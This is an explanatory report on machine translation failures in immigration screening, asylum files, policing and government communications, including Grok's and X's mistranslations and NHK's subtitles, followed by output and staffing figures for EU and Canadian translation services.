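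A mistranslation is much easier to miss when it reads as good English. A satirical post in Persian showed members of Iran's elite raising their hands, with the question "Whose child lives in America?", a joke about officials whose relatives live in the West. Microsoft's tool translated the question as "Who is the American?", which could sound like someone trying to identify a target. Systems have improved since 2019, particularly in fluency, so an officer today would probably see fewer garbled sentences and have fewer warnings that a translation is wrong.

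A draft internal USCIS review of a pilot programme concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient" for understanding social media posts. Another review, from June 2016, found that two cases with potentially damaging posts required native-level Arabic and knowledge of the region. The manual is undated, but it is probably newer than the 2016 review because the records request covered documents created from October 2017 onwards.

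The agency said it would not refuse a refugee because of social media information alone. This limits the harm one bad translation can do, but an officer can still count a mistranslated joke as one reason among several. Refused refugees can ask for a review, but according to refugee advocates, they usually receive little detail about the reasons. Someone whose joke counted against them might therefore not know there was anything to explain. A bad translation can also hide a genuine threat, and the officer would have no reason to look at the post again.

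It is hard to establish how widely US immigration agencies have used machine translation. Rest of World found that the translation companies LanguageLine, TransPerfect and Lionbridge had contracts with these agencies and that all three advertised machine translation. But each agency decides whether to use that service, so the contracts do not prove that any of them did. Neither the Justice Department, which runs the immigration courts, nor Immigration and Customs Enforcement responded when the news outlet Context asked about the tools in 2023.

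### An arrest over a morning greeting

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a mistranslated Facebook post. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, describes the post's picture of the man smiling beside a bulldozer at a building site in a West Bank settlement, with a coffee and a cigarette. He had written a good-morning greeting in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Police held him on suspicion of incitement, discovered the mistake while questioning him, and released him.

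No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest to *The Times of Israel*, but police would neither confirm nor deny the details in *Haaretz*, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The claim that police did not consult an Arabic speaker therefore rests on one newspaper's report. None of these reports names the officer who ordered the arrest or explains why police did not ask someone who knew Arabic.

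The cause of the software's error is also uncertain. Readers of Language Log, a linguistics blog, identified the caption as a single colloquial word, short for a wish that God give people a good morning, and offered informed guesses about the mistranslation. Some thought the software had confused the word with one for "slaughter them" that differs by one letter. Others suggested a similar word for "hurt", or a rare dictionary meaning of the same verb, "to attack in the morning". ProPublica notes that Facebook apologised for the error.

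Background knowledge, which sometimes helps people spot a bad translation, made this one more convincing. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the picture made "hurt them" more believable, and the police inferred from the two that an attack was planned. Someone who did not know about those attacks might have wondered why a smiling man with a coffee was threatening anyone. When a translation fits an officer's suspicion, the officer has all the more reason to have someone read the original.

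### One pronoun in an asylum file

Even a harmless-sounding mistranslation can damage an asylum case. Officials and judges often compare what an applicant said in an interview with what she wrote, and American law allows a judge to doubt her because of inconsistencies, even on points that are not central to the claim. If a translation changes a detail in only one of the two accounts, it introduces an inconsistency that was not in the applicant's own words.

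Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages, told Rest of World about a Pashto-speaking refugee she was working with in 2020, after a US court had rejected the woman's claim. The woman had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to refer to other people with her, and the judge rejected the claim over the discrepancy. When Mirkhail went over the documents, she found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

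The sentence containing "we" was presumably good English, and it was plausible because people often flee in groups. A judge who compared it with the interview would see a contradiction but would have no reason to suspect the translation. The error may have come from the word ما, which is spelled the same in Pashto and Persian. In Pashto it can mean "I" in sentences about the past, while in Persian, including the Afghan variety called Dari, it means "we". Software that confused the two languages could make this mistake, but this explanation is only a guess because Rest of World did not publish the original statement.

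The report also does not identify who ran the tool. It might have been a lawyer, an aid organisation, a contractor or the woman herself, and the remedy would differ in each case. A rule for immigration officers would not have helped if a lawyer's office had introduced the error. Browning (2026), in a law review article, treats agencies' use of AI separately from use by individual lawyers, and lists faulty translations among the dangers when immigration lawyers fail to check their tools. Browning writes that those translations affect asylum claims, visa applications and deportation proceedings.

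Other versions of the story make the cases hard to count. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described a recent case in which a machine translated "I" as "we" and a judge then rejected the claim. She said the language was Dari. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* mentions at least one Afghan refugee whose claim failed in the past year because of such errors. Mirkhail works for that organisation, a network of translators for migrants. The accounts may describe two or three separate refusals, or a single one whose details changed in the telling. None includes the court's decision.

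A much larger figure comes from one translator, who estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of his own Afghan asylum cases. Ariel Koren, the founder of Respond Crisis Translation, relayed the estimate to Context in September 2023, and it has circulated as a figure for Afghan asylum cases in general. She was referring to cases that had run into problems, not necessarily ones the applicants lost.

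Five months earlier, Muhammed Yaseen, a translator with the same organisation, had given Rest of World a similar figure. He said he expected at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be wrong if people relied on machines. His figure was a forecast, while Koren's version describes what one translator had seen. Neither figure comes from a count of files or is reliable evidence about Afghan applicants in general.

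The organisation's translators are well placed to recognise errors because they can read the originals. They are also likely to see a higher share of bad translations than is typical, since people whose papers have gone wrong have more reason to seek their help. The organisation refuses to use machine translation, and its members could lose work to it, but their accounts may still be accurate. Yaseen makes a more specific complaint that is easy to test. He says tools he tried could not translate military ranks and some Dari words for relatives. An error in a rank could matter a great deal to a former soldier whose claim rests on having served with American allies.

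Context also reported on a Brazilian man it called Carlos, who spent six months in immigration detention in California, unable to communicate with officials or other detainees. He cannot read or write, so he filled in his asylum papers by speaking Portuguese into a translation app on a tablet. After the form had gone to the court, Samara Zuza, the translator who later helped him, found that it gave the wrong city and state and that some sentences had come out reversed.

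Carlos could not check the form. Even a back-translation into Portuguese would have helped him only if someone read it aloud. Zuza believes the errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. He was free in May 2020, after the two had started working together, which fits her explanation but does not prove it. The decisions that kept him in detention might show whether she is right, if they give reasons, but Context does not quote them.

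## Mistranslated messages between governments

Carlos could not correct his asylum form because he could not read it. Machine mistranslations of governments' public statements are more likely to be caught, because the statements reach people who know the original language and journalists are quick to report embarrassing mistakes. Three such mistakes, two on the social network X and one on Japanese public television, are documented well enough to trace from the original words to what happened afterwards.

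### Thanks that became an accusation

For India's Republic Day in January 2026, President Mohamed Muizzu of the Maldives posted greetings in English on X. IANS's *Prime Minister's post on Maldives Prez's R-Day greetings misinterpreted by Grok* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi thanked him on 27 January in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. X displayed an incorrect English translation by Grok, its built-in AI assistant. Hindustan Times' *AI gone wrong* prints a corrected translation, in which Modi accepts Muizzu's good wishes, promises to continue their joint work for the citizens of both countries, and wishes Maldivians a happy and prosperous future.

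Grok's first translation was on a different subject from the original message. In it, the Maldives had held celebrations of India's "77th Independence Day", and its government had been "involved in the anti-India campaigns of the people". Hindustan Times saw this translation on X, so the evidence does not depend on screenshots, which are easy to fake.

The output kept a few pieces of the message, including the number 77. It left the Dhivehi word for "thank you" untranslated as "Sukuriyya", then repeated the word as if it were the name of a government. The rest of the translation resembles the invented but on-topic text in the Dinka and Kanuri tests.

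The phrase "anti-India campaigns" probably came from other writing about the two countries. The Diplomat's *India-Maldives war of words on social media triggers diplomatic row* (2024) describes an opposition campaign in the Maldives called "India Out" and Muizzu's election pledge to remove Indian security personnel. A model that could interpret little of the Dhivehi but recognised India and the Maldives might easily have continued with their best-known quarrel. This is a guess, because X had not explained the error when the Indian press reported it.

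The quarrel also made the false text more believable. An Indian reader who remembered "India Out" might have believed that Modi was complaining about it, although a reply to holiday greetings would be a strange place for a complaint. The broken English at the start gave readers some warning. If Grok had translated the opening correctly and invented only the accusation, fewer people would have doubted it.

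Users of X noticed the mistake, and one compared Grok's text with translations from ChatGPT and Perplexity. Some accused Grok of deliberate propaganda, with no evidence beyond the text. Republic World (2026) reported, on a page last updated at 13:34 Indian time on 27 January, that Grok was by then giving a more accurate version, so the wrong text stood for less than fourteen hours. Neither Hindustan Times nor NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* mentions any reaction from the Maldivian government. Muizzu had little need of Grok because Modi had written to him in Dhivehi. The mistranslation was most likely to mislead the Indian public, few of whom know the language.

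NDTV and Hindustan Times reported Modi's post differently. In NDTV's English version, he extends greetings to Muizzu on India's Republic Day, whereas in the text Hindustan Times printed, he accepts greetings from Muizzu. The second makes more sense, since the holiday is India's. NDTV does not say who translated its version, and its correction of a faulty translation may also be wrong.

### Three wrong names

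Ryosei Akazawa, Japan's trade minister, posted in Japanese on 28 October 2026 that he had met the visiting prime minister of Bangladesh, Tarique Rahman. The Straits Times' *Lost in translation* reports that X's English translation named Sheikh Hasina instead. Hasina lost power in a mass uprising in 2024 and lives in exile in India. Akazawa had attached photographs of himself with Rahman, so to English readers he appeared to have misnamed the man beside him.

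X had made the same mistake a day earlier. Yasutoshi Nishimura, a member of parliament and former trade minister, had also met Rahman, and the English version of his post said "Hasina". The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reported this the next day, when screenshots were already circulating. Its journalists put Nishimura's Japanese through Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini, and all three produced "Rahman", so the Japanese was clear and X's system was at fault.

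Akazawa complained to reporters on 6 November, nine days after his post, and by then he had two more examples. An online meeting with Kuwait's oil minister, Tareq Al-Roumi, had been translated as talks with Qatar's energy minister, and the translation of a post about the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, contained a wrong name, which is not given in the reports. X did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP.

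Hasina had governed for fifteen years before her fall, and Rahman had been in office for about eight months. In a translation model's training text, the words "Prime Minister of Bangladesh" therefore appear with her name far more often than with his. A system that relied on that pattern more than on the Japanese would make this mistake. The error in the Kuwaiti post may have a similar cause, because Qatar's energy minister is often in the news, but nobody outside X can confirm either explanation.

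"Prime Minister Hasina" does not look like a translation error. A reader in Brazil would probably accept it, and a reader in Dhaka would see the mistake at once but could reasonably blame the minister. Akazawa feared that Bangladeshis would think he did not know who their prime minister was. Worse, readers could think that a foreign minister or trade minister who names an exiled leader is refusing to recognise her successor. None of the reports mentions a complaint from Bangladesh, Kuwait or the United States, so the term "near-miss" in The Straits Times' headline seems about right.

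### Translation the author did not ask for

When a platform translates a post automatically, readers may not realize they are reading a translation. They haven't pasted the text into a translation program themselves, and may see only English words under the minister's name and photograph. NDTV reports that several users said this about Modi's post, warning that without a clear disclaimer, people could mistake Grok's translation for his own words.

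The platform, not the author, chooses the translation system and decides whether to correct the output. It can replace one version with another under the same post, so two people who read Modi's message on the same day could have read opposite statements. Akazawa, who reads Japanese, had little reason to look at the English version of his post. When he learned of the error, he could only ask X to fix the tool. Deleting the post would also have removed his correct Japanese text, and the screenshots would have remained.

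Neither politician chose to use machine translation, so neither can fairly be said to have over-relied on it in the ordinary sense. But a minister who posts about a foreign head of government can expect readers abroad, and an office that publishes only in Japanese leaves the English version to the platform's machine translation.

The simplest remedy is to post an authorised version beside the original. Japanese officials already do this for more formal texts. In February, the English page for *Congratulatory Letter from Prime Minister Takaichi to H.E. Mr. Rahman* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026) had the right name. Akazawa's ministry, METI, publishes English versions of his press conferences, such as *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). Both documents are labelled "provisional translation", and METI adds that its version is for reference only, which warns readers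 not to treat the English as authoritative. The same staff could have added a line of English under the photographs of Rahman in a few minutes.

An authorised version does not stop the platform from displaying its own machine translation. It also covers only the languages the office has chosen, so a Bengali reader may still get the machine translation. But the authorised version gives journalists something to quote, and anyone who sees two different names in English knows that one of them is wrong.

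Officials can also protect names in the original post. Muizzu's greeting tagged the X accounts of Modi and the Indian president, and a translation system is likely to copy an account name unchanged. Writing "Tarique Rahman" in Latin letters beside the Japanese might also preserve the name, though an office would have to test this. Someone should then check the translation from an account set to English. Nishimura's post had already been mistranslated when Akazawa published his, and a colleague who checked either one would have found the problem well before 6 November.

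A correction should be in the language of the error and contain the right words. Akazawa's complaint, reproduced in bdnews24.com's *Japan minister blames X translation tool for naming Hasina instead of Tarique* (2026), met only the first condition. He wrote it in English and called for a "fundamental review" of the platform. He explained that he had written the correct name in Japanese but never gave that name, so a reader who saw only the complaint would still not know whom he had met.

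Without automatic translation, most Indians could not have read their own prime minister's message, and ordinary posts would usually go untranslated. But a courtesy message in the recipient's language needs a version for everyone else, and its author can most easily supply one.

### The usual Chinese name for some Japanese islands

In April 2020, NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began offering automatic subtitles with the live stream of its English-language television channel. Software transcribed the audio into English subtitles, and Google's translation service translated those into other languages, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025). By 2022 viewers could choose among nine languages.

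On 10 February 2025, NHK's four o'clock news covered China's reaction to a meeting between the leaders of Japan and the United States. A staff member noticed that the Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands the Diaoyu Islands. Japan controls these uninhabited islands, and China claims them. NHK closed the subtitle service in all nine languages the same day and announced the decision on 12 February.

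When NHK reviewed the previous week, it soon found similar cases from the preceding few days, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025). The wording may well have appeared for much longer, since the service was almost five years old and the islands are often in the news. An employee raised the alarm, and as far as the reports show, the wording did not start a dispute between Japan and China.

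Whether this was a mistranslation depends on what the translation was for. Diaoyu is the ordinary Chinese name for the islands, and a competent translator with no instructions from NHK could well have used it, whereas no competent translator would turn Rahman into Hasina. The Chinese subtitle conveyed the meaning of the original well, but it contradicted the position of Japan, whose public broadcaster had published it.

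The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025) quotes one subtitle as "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture". The machine translation preserved Japan's territorial claim but used China's name for the islands, a combination neither government would have written.

The two kinds of fault need different remedies. A bilingual reviewer or a better system can catch a reference to the wrong prime minister. But a better system may make the naming problem worse, because developers reward translations that sound native, and the name that sounds native in Chinese is the one Japan rejects. An issuer has to tell the translator, human or machine, which names it requires. For a single pair of islands, this could be one entry in a list of fixed terms. Similar problems arise in other languages. For example, the usual Spanish name for the Falkland Islands is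 *Malvinas*, the name Argentina uses when it claims them.

NHK's standards for international programmes require it to convey the Japanese government's official views correctly, according to Jiji Press's *会長ら報酬返納、担当理事辞任 中国語ニュース放送問題で* (2024). The communications minister also has a legal power to specify some of what NHK broadcasts abroad. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Request for the Implementation of International Broadcasting in FY 2025* (2025) describes a request made under that power, which NHK accepted the same day. A foreign viewer could therefore reasonably read NHK's choice of name as close to official.

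NHK had also just been through a much worse incident. In August 2024, a Chinese contract worker reading the news on its Chinese-language radio departed from his script and called the islands Chinese territory. The director in charge of international services resigned, and four other executives, including the president, Nobuo Inaba, gave up half their pay for a month. The government then reprimanded the broadcaster, as Jiji Press reports in *NHK Faces Administrative Guidance over Chinese Staffer's Remarks*. When the subtitles went wrong five months later, the executives deciding how to respond had recently given up pay over a similar embarrassment, which may explain why they acted within hours.

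The service ended even though its subtitles had carried a warning that the translation was automatic and might not be complete. Such a warning prepares viewers for mistakes, but a Chinese viewer who saw the usual name had no reason to suspect one, and the words still appeared on NHK's channel. Inaba said that NHK had found the service inappropriate because the translations were "unstable", and that NHK urgently needed to develop its own translation system.

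When NHK closed the Ukrainian and Spanish subtitles because of a Chinese place name, it had learned that its live subtitles could contradict its own standards for days before anyone reacted. To keep the service responsibly, it would have needed people who could read each language while the programme was on air, or at least regular checks of recordings. A term list might have fixed that name overnight. NHK's own system would make it easier to fix names in advance, though someone would still have to identify them. The closure can still look excessive, and viewers who relied on the subtitles lost something useful.

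### When people do the translating

Human translators also produce official texts that mislead foreign readers. Bell (2022), an analyst at the University of Technology Sydney, examined disputes over the English versions of Chinese diplomatic statements. He found that translations from China's own foreign ministry vary in quality and sometimes carry a different message from the Chinese original. He attributes some of this to weak translation and says some may be intentional.

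Part of the gap exists because Chinese statements are aimed more at the public at home and English ones at foreigners, which gives a ministry reason to sound firmer in Chinese than in English. The English is also often an edited paraphrase, though a reader might expect the official's exact words. Bell recommends using professional translations of the Chinese where possible, but he adds that the ministry's English can be closer to what its diplomats tell other governments.

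An analyst in Canberra might put a Chinese ministry's statement through a translation program and get something much harsher than the ministry's own English version. The program may have made a mistake, or it may have correctly translated a harsh sentence that the ministry softened in English. If the analyst cannot read Chinese, she has no good way to tell which happened. Even if the program is right, the softer version may be the better guide to what Chinese diplomats are saying in private.

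Idioms cause trouble in both literal and free translation. In a July 2021 speech, Xi Jinping used a Chinese idiom about a broken and bleeding head to describe what awaited foreigners who tried to bully China. Many foreign newspapers translated it literally. The official English version used the phrase "collision course with a great wall of steel" and left out the blood. The idiom is a common way of describing a painful failure, so the literal version was too violent, but the official one was arguably too mild. Bell treats vivid physical images that seem out of place as a sign of an idiom translated word for word.

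Other differences would remain even if a machine or human translated the text perfectly. Bell writes that when a joint statement mentions "core interests", Chinese officials may understand a vague expression of goodwill as a commitment to specific obligations, and may later redefine those obligations.

Human interpreters can also make innocent mistakes. At a press conference in New Delhi in July 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Modi had just called her his "beautiful sister". According to Hiru News' *'Lost in translation' moment catches attention at India-Japan talks* (2026), he had called her only "my sister", and the interpreter had added the compliment. The Japanese government corrected the error five days later. The interpreter's mistake went uncorrected for longer than Grok's, even though it happened at a summit, where professional interpreting is the norm.

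So a ministry that replaces its machine with a human translator will still sometimes issue misleading sentences. But when China's foreign ministry publishes an English statement, it is answerable for the wording, and other governments can quote the statement back and ask what it meant. Nobody in Delhi meant anything by "anti-India campaigns", so the Maldives could not have asked an Indian official to defend the phrase.

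### Treaties, notes and decisions between states

The reports on the Modi, Akazawa and NHK incidents describe no decision between states that changed because of a machine translation. The only clear decision was NHK's decision to end its own subtitles. Outside communication between governments, machine translation has led officials to act wrongly against individuals, as when police arrested a man in 2017 over a Facebook greeting.

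The three incidents did little harm because the originals were public and correct, and the errors concerned a greeting, the names of people at meetings, and a place name, none of which required another government to decide anything. Modi's case could have gone worse. In January 2024, three Maldivian deputy ministers insulted or criticised him online after he posted photographs of Indian beaches, and the Maldivian government had to state that the opinions were personal, as DW reported. Real posts had already caused a diplomatic row between the two countries. During such a row, a mistranslated post in cleaner English might have drawn an angry official reply before anyone checked the Dhivehi original.

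All three cases involve publicly available material, so they offer little evidence about treaties, negotiations or diplomatic notes. Treaties have some protection because officials from both sides normally check the final wording in each authentic language before signing, and the Vienna Convention provides a procedure for correcting versions that disagree. An error from a machine-translated first draft can still survive if the reviewers are tired or the wording is plausible in both languages.

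A ministry may rely on machine translation when it receives a diplomatic note that the responsible desk officer cannot read, or when its delegation gets a new draft at midnight before a meeting at eight. Suppose a note says that a government "reserves its position" on a fishing quota, meaning that it has not yet decided, and the software translates this as "maintains its position". The officer reports that the other side has refused to move, and her minister withdraws an offer. The other government sees the withdrawal but does not know that a mistranslation caused it. Both governments would probably keep their papers confidential, so the press might never report the case.

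## Output and staffing figures from translation services

Governments rarely disclose who translated a diplomatic note, but some translation services publish how much they translate and how many people they employ. These figures help in judging whether an institution that produces more and more machine translation still has enough people to check it. They do not measure how often officials act on a wrong translation.

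### Pages at the European Commission

The translation department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, translates draft laws, official replies and press material into the Union's 24 official languages and runs a machine translation service called eTranslation. According to the Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026), the department produced 2,499,000 pages that year and eTranslation produced 890 million, up from 19 million in 2017. On average, eTranslation produced about as many pages each day as the department did in the whole year.

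The earlier figures in the table come from the European Commission's *2018 Annual Activity Report* (2019) and *Translating for Europe* (2024). The in-house figures are calculated from the totals and the outsourced shares.

| Year | Department's pages | Outsourced | Translated in-house | eTranslation's pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.03 million | 30.6% | 1.41 million | 19 million |
| 2018 | 2.25 million | 29.6% | 1.59 million | 41 million |
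| 2024 | 2.34 million | 30% | 1.64 million | 764 million |
| 2025 | 2.50 million | 36% | 1.60 million | 890 million |

In 2025 eTranslation produced about 356 times as many pages as the department. That ratio is misleading, mainly because most of eTranslation's pages probably have nothing to do with the Commission's work, while the department's 2.5 million pages were all translated for the Commission. eTranslation is free for EU institutions, public administrations, universities, small businesses, charities and candidates in EU recruitment competitions. In 2024 it had 124,999 registered users outside the EU institutions.

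The 2018 report allows a fairer comparison because it gives a separate figure for the Commission departments that order translations. They machine-translated about 2.57 million pages that year, which was 6% of the 41 million total and 60% more than a year earlier. This was already more than the 2.25 million pages that the translation department delivered, when the neural version of eTranslation was a few months old.

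Many of the pages are submitted by other software rather than by people. Interoperable Europe, an EU site about digital public services, describes a connection that lets other programs send text to eTranslation. By 2018, systems for resolving consumer disputes online and for exchanging social security records between countries were using it. The Commission also offers a free plugin that translates whole websites. Pages translated in these ways are included in the count whether or not anyone reads them.

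Automatic use may also explain why the count varies so erratically. It fell by a quarter in 2020, fell again in 2022, and rose from 197 million pages in 2023 to 764 million in 2024. Staff don't change their habits that abruptly, but a few large websites or databases could cause such swings by connecting or disconnecting. The timeline in the European Commission's *AI-based multilingual services* lists a glossary and several drafting tools as new in 2024 but doesn't link them to the jump.

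The same page can also appear in both totals, because translators can use eTranslation's raw output as a starting point for the department's finished translations. Two-thirds of the translators regularly used machine translation in 2018.

The starting figure is uncertain. The 2018 report gives machine output for 2017 as 30 million pages rather than 19 million, perhaps because it includes the older system that eTranslation replaced. On that basis, output has grown thirtyfold since 2017 rather than nearly fiftyfold.

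### Fewer staff and more contractors

Politico Europe (2023) reported, from Commission figures, that the Commission's translation department had shrunk by 17% in ten years. CafeTran Trainer (2023), a member of a translators' forum, quoted the underlying numbers in *Who killed the EU's translators?*: about 2,450 permanent staff in 2013 and about 2,000 in 2023. The department had 1,944 staff in 2024 and 1,895 in 2025. Staffing has clearly fallen, although these later totals may not count the same groups as the earlier ones.

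Over roughly the same period, the department's output rose. It translated 1,760,615 pages in 2012, according to TermCoord's *Translation in the European Union* (2013), and 42% more in 2025. Machine translation may have helped fewer people produce more to some extent, but outside contractors account for nearly all the growth since 2018. Their output rose from about 670,000 pages that year to about 900,000 in 2025, while in-house output hardly changed.

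The department had planned for this, aiming in 2018 to outsource 37% of its pages by 2020, but it had still not quite reached that target in 2025. It still needs in-house staff to check and grade contractors' translations, and in 2018 it ended 31 contracts with suppliers who kept delivering unacceptable work. When the Commission published its long-term budget proposals that spring, some contractors could not meet the sudden peak in demand, and much of the extra work went back to the department's own translators.

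### Words in the Canadian government

Canada's Translation Bureau translates for the federal government and Parliament, mostly between English and French. Its machine translation system, GCtranslate, launched in June 2025 as PSPC Translate, at first for staff of the department that houses the bureau. According to the bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* (2026), professional translators translated about 253 million words and GCtranslate about 380 million.

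The professionals' total covers April 2025 to March 2026, while GCtranslate's runs to 30 June 2026 and apparently starts at its launch nearly thirteen months earlier. The professionals therefore averaged about 21 million words a month and GCtranslate about 30 million. Because GCtranslate is a tool for the public service, a closer comparison excludes the 43 million words that professionals translated for Parliament, which widens the gap.

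Machine output will probably grow. For most of the period only a handful of departments had GCtranslate. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) gives 30 April 2026 as the start of the wider roll-out and March 2027 as its expected end. By the end of June, 69 federal organisations could use the tool.

Capital Current, an Ottawa news site, mistakenly reported that the earlier version translated more than 60 million words, or 3,000 pages, each workday, which would put 20,000 words on every page. The 60 million words must be the total for the three-month trial. At the government's usual count of about 375 words to a page, that is roughly 2,500 pages a workday.

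About 93% of professional translators' work for departments is from English into French, and 7% is from French into English. For the machine translation tool GCtranslate, the split is 70% to 30%. Public servants used GCtranslate to translate about 114 million words from French into English. The professionals translated at most 15 million in that direction, not counting work for Parliament or by translators posted to particular departments.

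Most of those 114 million words therefore probably come from texts that no one would have sent to the bureau. Some will be emails and drafts by French speakers who used to write in English to save their colleagues trouble. Others will be French documents that an English speaker wanted to read. The department has noticed an increase in French-to-English translation since the tool arrived, a spokesperson told Capital Current.

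All this work is domestic and between two languages that machines translate well, and many people in the public service read both. If a ministry used such a tool for letters in Somali, far fewer of its staff could notice a mistake.

On 31 March 2026 the bureau had 1,172 employees. Of these, 683 were translators, including people on leave and managers who do not translate. In May 2025, *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) put the workforce at 1,300. If both figures count staff the same way, the bureau lost about a tenth of its staff in under a year. The translators' union told Reevely and Hemmadi that the bureau's five-year plan would cut a quarter of the staff by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. Capital Current later reported the union's estimate as 339 workers who "will lose their jobs". Since 339 is about a quarter of 1,300, the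 two claims probably describe the same plan, and the first suggests that the bureau would leave positions unfilled rather than dismiss people.

When a department starts using a free translation website instead of the bureau, the bureau loses income but its salary costs don't fall. The fund that covers its work outside Parliament took in C$141.6 million in 2025–26 and spent C$146.3 million, including C$111.2 million on pay.

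### The dispute in Luxembourg

The Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union, in Luxembourg, works for EU agencies rather than the Commission and is funded by their fees. Regulations oblige some agencies to use it. Others have begun using cheaper freelancers or their own tools, according to Paperjam (2025), a Luxembourg business magazine that investigated staff complaints.

The Centre translated 491,728 pages in 2024, 19% fewer than the year before and 34% fewer than the 746,965 pages that Slator (2017) reported for 2016. Revenue fell by almost 14% in 2024, and the Centre ran a €4.9 million deficit on spending of €42.5 million. More than 60% of the 2016 pages were EU trade marks, which are short and repetitive, so part of the lost work may be text that suits machine translation unusually well. Paperjam does not break down the 2024 page count.

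Translators nevertheless said they had more to do. In March 2025 their union, Union Syndicale Luxembourg, sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 184 staff, and 73% responded. Of the translators, 77% said their workload was rarely or never sustainable without harm to their health or the quality of their work, and 66% were thinking of leaving because of how management ran the Centre. Across the whole staff, 60% considered deadlines too tight to meet in normal conditions.

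Translators' workloads can grow even when the number of pages falls. Translators said that the Centre often left posts empty after people retired or resigned, and that some language teams had shrunk from eight or nine members to three or four. The Centre was also sending less work to freelancers. Machine translations still needed revision. As one employee put it, "We still have to double-check what the AI produces because of its hallucinations."

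The highest workload figures warrant caution. One translator described a week at 200% of the normal workload as calm and said recent months had been closer to 500% or 600%. The same person said translators used to do around eight pages a day and now do well over ten, an increase of perhaps a third. The percentages may measure work assigned rather than finished, or a machine-translated page may count as less than a full one. Paperjam reports that a couple of translators confirmed the multiples, but nobody outside the Centre can check them without records of hours or assignments.

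Management disputed this account. It said that it discouraged overtime, recorded it when urgent requests made it necessary, and compensated staff for it. It also said that existing staff and outside suppliers covered the work, and that the Centre had to recruit cautiously because it finances itself. In the Centre's own 2024 well-being survey, which 67% of staff answered, 74% of respondents rated their well-being at six or more out of ten. The Centre also met 99.7% of its deadlines, and staff turnover fell from 10.2% in 2023 to 5.3% in 2024.

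Each side's evidence has weaknesses. The union wrote its questionnaire after it had already told management that there was a "structural crisis", and dissatisfied staff had more reason to reply. Management's survey did not separate translators from other staff, and six out of ten is a middling score. Low turnover is also hard to interpret because specialised translators have few other potential employers in Luxembourg. The deadline figure shows only that the pages were delivered on time, and translators told Paperjam that they met deadlines by working late and at weekends.

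In November 2025, Fernand Kartheiser, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission about reports of burnout at the CdT. The Commission answered in January 2026, and Paperjam magazine criticised that answer in the title of its article, *Brussels turns a blind eye to reports of burnout at the CdT* (2026).

### How an institution becomes dependent

Critics of these changes give a plausible account of how institutions come to depend on machine translation, but the figures support some parts of it much better than others. In this account, when another translation costs almost nothing, staff have more texts translated and send fewer of them to professionals. Managers then see fewer requests and leave posts empty. Machine output keeps growing while the people who could check it retire, until the institution can no longer return to human translation.

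The best evidence that cheap output creates demand comes from Canada, where public servants now have French texts translated into English. The Justice Department's own tool, JUSTranslate, provides further evidence. In its first year it handled about 20,000 documents and more than 57 million words, including tests. The department acknowledged that the Translation Bureau would otherwise have done some of this work, which implies that nobody would have ordered the rest. eTranslation's growth is weaker evidence because so much of it comes from new users and automatic connections.

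Canada's Translation Bureau reported that departments' demand for professional translation fell 17% in 2023–24, although "all indicators are showing that content creation is on the rise", according to a presentation obtained by Reevely and Hemmadi. The bureau concluded that public servants were using free websites and that departments were building their own tools. This explanation is plausible, but the bureau was also arguing for an official tool and had no direct count of what people pasted into Google Translate. The official tool, GCtranslate, cannot have caused the fall because it was introduced at least a year later. It was partly a response to this shift, since officials worried about sensitive documents ending up on foreign servers.

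The union's vice-president, Antoine Hersberger, claims that departments that switch to AI tools usually return to human translators within a few months after finding serious mistakes. If that were common, it would stop the sequence early. He gave no numbers, and the departments that return are those that noticed a problem.

At the European Commission, requests for professional translation rose, probably because EU regulations must exist in all the official languages and law-making accounts for more than half of the translation department's pages. A Commission official can skip the translators for an internal memo but not for a regulation. Machine translation apparently does not reduce demand for professional translators where a rule requires their use. Demand at the Luxembourg Centre is less protected because only some of its client agencies have to use it.

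In 2018, the Commission's translation department gave up 44 posts under a Commission-wide staffing decision, even though demand was the second highest in 18 years, so a lack of work cannot explain the cuts. Politico's figures show only a correlation between falling staff numbers and growing machine use. The cuts may even have led managers to rely more on machines to get through the work.

Automation other than machine translation can also reduce the number of posts in a translation service. In *LING Restructuring* (2026), Union Syndicale objected to the loss of 46 support posts in the language units of another EU translation service, apparently that of the Council, where national ministers meet. Twelve of the posts were to be kept in a mobile team. The reason given for the cuts was document-formatting software that was not yet working.

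Fewer people can check translations than the staff totals suggest. Language experts make up 68% of the Commission department, or about 1,290 people for 24 languages. That averages about 54 per language, and most of them already have a full workload of legislation. The department adjusts its quality control to the risk of each text. In 2018 it introduced a way to record translations that got a lighter check than their risk called for, which implies that this happens.

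Quality did not visibly drop, at least up to 2018. The share of translations that the Commission had to correct formally fell from 0.42% in 2015 to 0.17% in 2018. This is good evidence about legal texts, because national authorities and lawyers read them closely in every language. But the rate includes only errors that someone found and considered worth a formal correction, and it does not cover raw machine translation.

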